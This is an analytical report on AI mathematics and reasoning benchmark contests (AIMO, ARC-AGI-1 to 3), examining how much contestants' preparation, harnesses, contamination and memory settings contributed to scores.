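This format encouraged answer voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the system submits the most common answer. Voting doesn't work for proofs, since two correct proofs rarely match word for word. The format also gives full marks for a correct number reached by bad reasoning. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician who advised the prize, as saying that the next breakthrough would come from "solidifying the concept of proof" and that the prize was a useful target for such research. However, the first three progress prizes did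 not ask for proofs.

### Numina and NVIDIA

Numina, a small non-profit, won the first contest and its $131,072 prize with a score of 29 out of 50. It trained an openly available mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in two steps, as described in *The recent AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle*. The model first learned to write out its reasoning, and then to turn that reasoning into Python code, usually using an algebra library. Running the code avoided arithmetic errors. The system made 48 attempts at each problem and chose its answer by a vote among them.

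A team from NVIDIA won the second contest in 2025, scoring 34 out of 50 and earning $262,144. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on millions of solutions written by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The trained model combined written reasoning with Python. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, in the last days of the contest team members in the United States submitted a model each evening and waited five hours for its score, then colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland spent the day adjusting it.

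The NVIDIA team also developed GenSelect as an alternative to voting. A model compares several candidate solutions and picks the best one, so it can choose a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached.

The three contests differed too much for their scores to form a single trend:

| | First (2024) | Second (2025) | Third (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of problems | Below national olympiad | National olympiad | IMO |
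| Hardware | Older Kaggle chips | Several small L4 chips | One H100, a much more powerful chip |
| Best score out of 50 | 29 (Numina) | 34 (NVIDIA) | 46 (top of the leaderboard) |

The organisers announced that the second problem set would be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork should not be enough (Rute, 2024, *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*). NVIDIA therefore scored its extra five points on harder problems, but it also had better hardware and could build on a year's progress in open models.

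The score of 46 for the third contest comes from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a study by one of the contestants that does not name the team that earned it. It is a leaderboard score, not a confirmed winning result. If nobody did better, the top team missed the $1.6 million jackpot by one problem.

### A closed model on the same problems

In March 2025 the organisers tested o3-preview, an unreleased early version of OpenAI's o3, on problems from the second contest. Nitarach reports that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough computing power, compared with 34 for the best open entry on Kaggle.

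The 16-point gap reflects both a better model and more computation. Kaggle entrants had five hours on small chips, and o3-preview did not have to run on them. A fair comparison would also need the same rule for choosing a final answer, because a system that can make many attempts gains a lot from a reliable way to pick the right one. The result shows that the problems were within reach of AI in early 2025, so by then the contest was measuring what people could do with open models on limited hardware.

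### Clever prompts or a better model?

Nitarach's study of the third contest measured how much a contestant's own adjustments helped. The base system used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. After start-up time and a safety margin, it had 17,100 seconds for 50 problems, or just under six minutes each. It made eight attempts at a time, with Python available, and stopped early if four gave the same answer. The final vote gave more weight to attempts in which the model had been more confident.

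Voting helps less when attempts tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight attempts and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to only 2.6. Nitarach therefore tried giving the attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, in the hope that they would make different mistakes.

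| System | Scores out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 8 attempts, 21 runs | 39.3 on average, from 34 to 42 |
| The same with three mixtures of instructions | 40, 40 and 38 |
| The same, told to write code first | 41, 38 and 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8 attempts | 35, 28 and 30 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 |

Switching to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same release, lowered the score by about eight points. None of the changes to the instructions reliably helped. The first run with code-first instructions scored 41, but the average fell to 37.7 after two more runs. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score because each attempt then had less time.

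Nitarach concludes that the choice of model matters four times as much as any change to the prompt. That ratio oversimplifies the results, since telling the model to classify each problem first lowered the score by 3.3 points. The study also can't rule out small gains from prompt changes, because most variants had only one run and scores from identical runs of the base system had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Detecting a true gain of one point would take around 45 runs of each version.

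Nitarach's explanation for the failure is weaker than the result itself. The paper argues that the attempts were already uncorrelated because all 19 estimates of ρ were negative. But whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the formula behind those estimates simplifies to −1/(N − 1), however many succeeded. This gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, the values the paper reports. The estimates therefore don't show whether the attempts made the same mistakes.

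Better selection among the model's answers could probably have raised scores more than better prompts. By the organisers' figures, at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was correct on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and at least one of 100 on about 49. The model could often find the right answer, but the vote did not always choose it. Nitarach puts the loss at six points from the best run, which scored 42, but the difference between 45.5 and 42 is 3.5. Six is roughly the gap from an average run, and part of that gap comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight.

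Luck also affected the leaderboard. On Nitarach's figures, an unchanged system had a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42 on any one run. Someone who submitted it 42 times, as Nitarach did, would have had a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once. If a thousand teams had done so, the same bell curve predicts one or two scores of 46 by chance alone. This estimate is unreliable so far from the average, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points among the top scores.

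### Borrowed ability

All these entries depended on models that larger developers had trained and released for their own reasons. Numina built on DeepSeek's work, and NVIDIA built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. Nitarach did no training and still averaged more than NVIDIA's winning score from the previous year. The problems were meant to be harder than that year's, but Nitarach had a much better chip.

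The results therefore reflected the quality of openly available models at least as much as the contestants' skill. In the first two rounds, the winners had to do substantial further training on their models, and the prize money plausibly attracted that work. By the third, contestants could get most of the way to a winning score with a model they had downloaded. If the large developers had stopped releasing strong models, a bigger prize would have done little to replace them, since few Kaggle teams could afford to train one from scratch.

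There is no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic entered. They could not have collected a prize with their best models without making them public, and even the full jackpot was small compared with the cost of building such a model. OpenAI took part indirectly, by allowing the o3-preview test and releasing gpt-oss. NVIDIA is also a large company, but it earns its money from chips and already published many of its models.

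It is also unclear how much the contest changed what NVIDIA worked on. A member of its team said they would have been working on mathematical reasoning even without Kaggle. The company later used the methods in Llama Nemotron Ultra, one of its general-purpose models, and Ivan Moshkov from the winning team led the paper on NVIDIA's 2026 IMO entry. This is good evidence that the work was useful outside the contest, but the prize may have added little more than a deadline and an independent test.

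### Datasets and models for others to use

Numina's most lasting contribution was probably its release of the two datasets behind its winning model. Other open projects trained on them, including Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Numina had a stronger reason than most research groups to publish its data, because the prize rules made this a condition of payment.

Researchers also study the entries themselves. In the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, launched in 2026, participants get access to leading AIMO systems and must predict whether a model that solved a problem did so robustly, based on its behaviour and internal workings. To test this, the organisers rewrite problems as templates, change details such as the side lengths of a triangle, and check whether the model still succeeds.

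Štefánik and colleagues report that such changes could mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2 and versions of Gemini and Qwen. In their preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a method based on the model's confidence predicted robustness with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They describe the DeepSeek model as one of the three highest-ranked in the third AIMO contest, which would be surprising because Nitarach lost so many points by moving to a 20-billion-parameter model.

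The challenge tests whether a model would still be right if the numbers in the question changed, which a numerical score can't show. AIMO now also requires entrants to provide training reports, which should make it easier to find out what each team's preparation contributed.

### A contest for fully open models

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest that addressed both the reliance on borrowed models and the lack of proofs. Teams may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data and methods as well as the finished models. This excludes gpt-oss, whose training data OpenAI did not publish. Experts grade the teams' written proofs of six IMO-style problems.

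Anyone can search these models' original training data for problems like those in the contest, which makes contamination much easier to check. A team's own work can also matter more, because the permitted models are weaker than the best open-weight ones. But with only six problems, one lucky proof could decide the ranking.

### The unclaimed $5 million

Nobody appears to have claimed the grand prize, even though NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 IMO earned a gold-level score. The entry seems to satisfy most of the principles that AIMO Prize had proposed by 2024. It received the problems as text and produced readable proofs, official graders marked them, and NVIDIA openly released the system afterwards.

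The remaining condition is that the model must perform at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition, so a gold-level score elsewhere does not count. Moshkov and colleagues mention the prize only in a footnote and do not say they were competing for it.

AIMO has reason to insist on its own test. Nemotron-Cascade-2, a smaller NVIDIA model, had been announced as reaching gold level on the 2025 IMO problems, but the organisers found that gpt-oss-120b beat it on the third contest's problems, whether each model had one attempt or a hundred.

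## What did preparation contribute to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores?

Olympiad problems are a genre that pupils and AI developers can practise. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make practice useless. Each puzzle follows a different rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. In this made-up puzzle, numbers stand for colours, as they usually do when language models receive the grids. The background is 0, green is 3 and magenta is 6.

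```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
3 0 0     0 0 0     0 6 0     0 0 0     6 0 3
0 0 6  →  0 0 0     0 3 0  →  0 6 0     3 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     3 0 6     0 0 0     0 3 0     0 0 0
```

The coloured cells fall and pile up, so the answer has an empty top row, 6 0 0 in the middle and 3 0 3 at the bottom. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The solver has two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right.

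Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted puzzles that needed almost no prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) says that solvers need only ideas that children typically acquire before age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy public puzzles for training and 400 harder public ones for evaluation. Another 100 are private, and contest entries attempt them on computers with no internet connection. In 2024 the organisers added 100 semi-private puzzles for testing commercial models. These have never been published, but the organisers have to send them to the companies' servers, so they could leak. Scores on the different sets can't be compared directly, partly because the public evaluation puzzles have generally been easier than the private ones.

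### The contests

| Contest | Puzzles | Prize money | Teams | Best private score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | 20% |
| ARCathons, 2022 and 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 each | Not reported | 33% |
| ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | $1.1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% |
| ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24% |

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in 2024. Most of the money was for the first team to score 85%, which would have earned $600,000 in 2024 or $700,000 in 2025. No team came close, so the top-scoring teams shared $50,000 each year. MindsAI scored 55.5% in 2024 but gave up any prize by keeping its code secret, so the ARChitects took first place with 53.5%.

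The contest still drew companies for which these sums were small. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on ARC, and were surprised that start-ups had changed their plans to do so. They concluded that progress prizes would not persuade such companies to share their methods.

### How contestants prepared

The 2020 winner used program search. Its developer wrote a library of simple grid operations, and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced all the examples in a puzzle. If the library included "let everything fall", that single operation would solve the made-up puzzle. But a library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones, so the method finds only short programs.

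Short programs were enough to solve much of ARC-AGI-1. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), reports that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%, nearly all by some form of program search.

Language models made the program search more targeted. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and correct the most promising ones. This scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly, so most of the 43% depended on the harness.

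MindsAI and the ARChitects used test-time training, which means training the model during the contest on each new puzzle's own examples. For instance, the system might hide the second example's output and train the model to predict it from the first example. It then makes more practice material by rotating or recolouring all the grids in the same way. Chollet and colleagues found that no system that predicted grids directly had scored above 11% without this training.

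Test-time training prepares a model for a single puzzle after the model has received it, much as AlphaProof practised on variants of an olympiad problem. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows this because the system learns something new during the test.

Training on synthetic puzzles is closer to ordinary exam practice. One tool, RE-ARC, generates unlimited new examples of the 400 training puzzles, and another project released 400,000 puzzles in the same style. NVIDIA's NVARC team, which won in 2025, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on synthetic puzzles, and added test-time training. It scored 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder edition, at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

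Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested whether further training would improve NVARC's model. A later version of the model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Extra training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the contest's four chips raised it to 33.06%. The researchers also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, but training on these brought no further gain.

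So more practice puzzles don't necessarily raise a model's score, at least when it has already seen millions. These synthetic puzzles also differed from ARC's in obvious ways. For example, the output grid was the same size as the input in only 10% of their examples, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles.

### Small models that can only solve grids

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters, fewer than a thousandth as many as a typical large language model. It stores a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*). It typically updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle many times before giving a final answer.

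TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Nguyen and Trinh specify that the ARC-AGI-2 score came from the public evaluation puzzles. That score beat the 4.9% that Jolicoeur-Martineau gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that can also write essays and computer programs. TRM learned no language. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), models of this type train from scratch on the contest's puzzles. The same design also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, but only after separate training on Sudoku.

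Cognizant, an IT services company, went further by training a 75-million-parameter model only on ARC-related data. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a score of about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, after a little over four hours of training and testing on a single chip. The model's entire vocabulary is ten colours and four punctuation marks for laying out grids. Its training included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers.

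These are the company's own figures, and the model might do worse on hidden puzzles. OpenAI's o3-preview, for example, scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles but 75.7% on the semi-private ones with the same settings. Still, TRM and Cognizant's model show that a system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 with no ability outside coloured grids. On ARC-AGI-2, Cognizant's model scored only about 17%, or 22% when eight copies worked together.

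A system can solve some ARC puzzles without first training on others. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, searching for the most compact description that fits the examples. It scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. However, its developers knew what ARC puzzles look like when they designed it.

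### OpenAI's o3-preview

In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates several times because OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview. Its current figures are $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the larger one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 and $20,000. On both sets of figures, the larger run cost at least 100 times as much per puzzle and scored 12 points higher. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

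OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this because those puzzles exist for training. Kaggle contestants used them too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the puzzles had helped.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 comes close to such a test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it had not directly trained this version on ARC, though ARC Prize thinks the model had probably picked up some ARC material indirectly.

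The drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't measure the value of the training puzzles, because other things had changed too. The released o3 was a different model, it had less test-time compute, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. A forum comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, argues that the difference between the models doesn't mean OpenAI tailored the earlier one to ARC. OpenAI described the ARC puzzles as a tiny fraction of its training data.

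The released model's score is more useful as a lower limit. The model scored 53%, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, without direct training on ARC or a special harness, so most of that gain probably came from better reasoning. It is less clear why o3-preview scored higher still, at 75.7%.

### ARC-AGI-2

By then the organisers had lost confidence in ARC-AGI-1. Program search could solve too many of its puzzles, and four years of contests had used the same 100 private puzzles. Contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about what worked.

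ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. For example, a solver might have to stack shapes at one side of the grid, with the colour of their outlines determining which side. Chollet and colleagues tried candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved, which is what the organisers mean when they say that people can solve 100% of the puzzles. Individual participants correctly solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted.

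Almost every system's score fell to near zero on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' 2024 system dropped from 56% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 2.5%, and the released o3 dropped from 53% to 3%. The organisers treat anything below 5% as noise. Both the specialist system and the general-purpose model had evidently relied on the older puzzles being simple.

Scores then rose quickly:

| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
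|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting (April 2025) | Hidden | 3% | $2.52 |
| NVARC (November 2025) | Hidden | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | Hidden | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Hidden | 38% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness (late 2025) | Hidden | 54% | $31 |
| Cognizant's small model (2026) | Public | 17% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no time limit (2026) | Hidden | 42% | $0.45 |

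The best commercial models passed 90% in 2026, well above the average participant in the organisers' tests.

The organisers call Poetiq's harness a refinement loop. It works much like the proof-checking loops for olympiad problems, and it suits ARC because the system can check any proposed rule against the examples. ARC Prize (2025) considers such harnesses specific to their domain, but Poetiq says its harness produced a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, so the gain did not depend on a quirk of one model.

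Preparation for ARC seems to have mattered less for reasoning models than for NVARC's small specialist. Nguyen and Trinh adapted Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available reasoning model, to the contest's limits of four modest chips and 12 hours. They trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and changed how it used its time. Its score rose from 27% to 44%, mostly because of the change in time use. The original model scored 42% without a time limit.

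Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger Qwen model. To free memory, they removed parts of the model, based partly on which parts it used on ARC training puzzles. They also gave it a tool for checking programs. The score was still well short of the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the remaining gap in the contest was partly due to the difficulty of fitting a strong model onto cheap hardware.

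### Practising on millions of lookalikes

The organisers suspect that the large laboratories' models have had far more ARC practice than anyone has disclosed. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do it:

1. Have a model write new puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning behind the correct answers.
4. Repeat until it has practised on millions of puzzles.

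With so many practice puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle would resemble one in the training data, and the model could solve it largely by recognising its type.

Gemini 3 Deep Think had almost certainly seen ARC material. The organisers' evidence is that it used ARC's colour code unprompted in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Two different names picked at random from ARC's ten colours would match both numbers only about once in 90 tries.

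The model's knowledge of the colour code is weak evidence that it had practised on millions of puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2019, and contestants have posted hundreds of their programs online, so a model could learn the code from these without any special training. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule.

Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helps models solve the puzzles, but they can't say by how much, or whether it was deliberate. Giving a model the same hidden puzzles with the numbers for the colours swapped would show whether it depends on the familiar colour code, but not how many similar rules it had practised. Testers would need puzzles of a kind developers had not seen to find that out, which is partly why the organisers replaced still grids with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

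The small models show that heavy practice can produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1, so the organisers' worry is reasonable, although this evidence is indirect. On ARC-AGI-2, Cognizant's model reached only 17% and the improved NVARC model 33%, so practice on ARC-style puzzles has not been enough for small models to match the best commercial scores. A much larger model might gain more from such practice.

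### Progress on many tests at once

The organisers also make the best case that the scores reflect real progress. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base language models, which answer without a reasoning stage, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Those models had also trained on web data that included a lot of ARC material, so ordinary exposure to it can't explain why reasoning models did so much better.

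Reasoning models were also improving outside ARC. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and programming contests, and coding agents became useful enough to sell widely. Practice on ARC puzzles is very unlikely to have caused all of this. The organisers consider ARC's main achievement to be detecting the change early, with o3-preview.

But developers also trained their models for mathematics and programming, so higher scores on all these tests could partly reflect separate preparation for each. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of background knowledge and a way to check their answers. Mathematics, programming and ARC puzzles all provide such checks. On this view, the models have a general method of reasoning, but it works much better on familiar material.

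That would explain both the broad progress and the signs of ARC exposure. It also makes the later scores harder to interpret than o3's. OpenAI described the ARC training it gave o3-preview and said it didn't directly train the released version on ARC. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, from 3% to above 90%, came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with the puzzles unless the models' developers disclose how much ARC-style material they used.

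## Did ARC-AGI-3 resist targeted preparation?

A player starts an ARC-AGI-3 game without knowing its rules or aim. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The game waits until the player acts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which released the games in March 2026, tells AI models only that they are playing a game and their goal is to win.

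In a game called CD82, for example, one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover this and then work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the top left corner, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt.

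### Keeping the games unfamiliar

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones would be less useful. It uses 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models. It guards the other 55 more closely and uses them for its contest.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They consider two games too similar if, for example, each takes a 100-line program to solve but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both.

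*ARC-AGI-3* defines task-specific overfitting as testing an agent on public games that developers prepared it for. Domain-specific overfitting is preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, using artificial lookalikes or strategies written into a harness. The official leaderboard should discount both.

To demonstrate task-specific overfitting, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The official leaderboard therefore leaves out public-game scores. It also excludes tailored harnesses, which the foundation can enforce because it runs the official tests itself. But the foundation can't see what a company used to train its model, so it has to trust that the company didn't train on lookalike games.

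### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent earns

min( 1.15, h / a )²

for that level. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who completed the level. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average over all its levels, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

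Suppose an agent completes levels 1 to 3 of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions as people do on each. It earns (1/2)² = 0.25 for each of those levels and nothing for the other two, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%. If it had matched the human number of actions on those three levels, it would have scored 40%. If it had completed all five levels with twice as many actions as people, it would have scored 25%.

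A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a system couldn't finish the games. A typical person wouldn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's figure is more plausible, because many testers didn't finish and squaring the ratio heavily penalises anyone slower than the median.

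To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow agent would have earned at most 4% for the level. But an agent stopped on level 2 also can't play the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

### Harnesses for the public games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. Duke University's harness let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

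These two results don't fully support the foundation's conclusion that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from, yet the harness helped greatly with one and not at all with the other. Success on a few games is therefore a poor guide to performance on the next one.

Later harnesses did well on all the public games. *Schema* (2026) tested one harness with four combinations of model and setting, and scores rose from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. With this harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each finished all 25 games. With their makers' general-purpose coding tools, which let a model take notes and run programs, they finished 14 and 15 respectively, more than half of the games.

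It is unclear how much of this success would carry over to the private games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another agent, whose developers gave it no game-specific rules but developed it mostly on a single public game. They acknowledge that only the private games can directly test how well their approach generalises.

### The contest

Entrants in the ARC Prize 2026 contest may prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as much as they like, but the foundation scores them on hidden games. The contest has $2 million in prizes across three tracks. The ARC-AGI-3 track offers $850,000, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

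A 2025 trial contest with three hidden games had favoured specialised systems. Tufa Labs won it with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up mapped the screens it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both mostly searched for winning moves by trying many possibilities.

Tufa Labs also led the 2026 contest at its first milestone, on 30 June, this time with a general-purpose model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays by writing and running Python code, and the harness drops the oldest messages when the context window is full. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found hand-made tools made the model play worse. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to showing the model images of the board.

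The second- and third-placed entries both used Google's Gemma-4-31B. The third had an elaborate system for generating and comparing possible moves, but its best run had that system switched off entirely. Its developer also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones. These are contestants' own accounts, and ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give the scores, but the accounts suggest that systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 were adding little by then.

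Submissions closed on 2 November, and the organisers scheduled the final results for 4 December.

### From 0.5% to 30%

Commercial models' scores on the semi-private games rose slowly at first:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models' games. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such facts into a plan. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to line the container up before using it.

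At that stage, familiarity with other games also hindered both models, which mistook new games for ones such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 suggested that one game might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

The test changed slightly during this period. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers rewrote the prompt to invite models to keep notes from one move to the next. They didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may therefore explain part of the rise to 1.5%, but probably not the much larger gains that followed.

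Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also finished five public games that no other model had beaten. The organisers had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, so its best possible score may have been higher.

### The dispute over memory

Five days after ARC Prize published that result, OpenAI argued that its model had scored lower because of the official harness. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe two problems with the harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

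First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 screens at most, and a game can last hundreds of moves.

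OpenAI changed both. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's earlier thoughts, and "compaction" summarises old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't valid because GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones. The ratio might well change, but the estimate shows that OpenAI's result isn't evidence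 that its model was ahead.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that were available to any customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

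This distinction is sensible, since a memory feature that helps with every long task isn't preparation for these games. It would be harder to apply if a company designed a general feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, because the feature would still help other customers and outsiders would have to guess why the company had built it.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses a company's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best semi-private scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

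OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted the higher figure, as EconoTimes (2026) notes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. But OpenAI had already tried the same two settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it possible to compare the models as well as the harnesses:

| | Official or Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
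|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% semi-private | 98.6% semi-private |

The newer model did far better with either kind of harness. With the memory features, it scored 98.6%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on easier games. The near-perfect score therefore depended on both the model and the harness.

Astra did almost as well on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none", scoring 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness. If that setting turns off private reasoning, as its name suggests, there was no reasoning to retain, so the improvement must have come mainly from a fuller record of the game.

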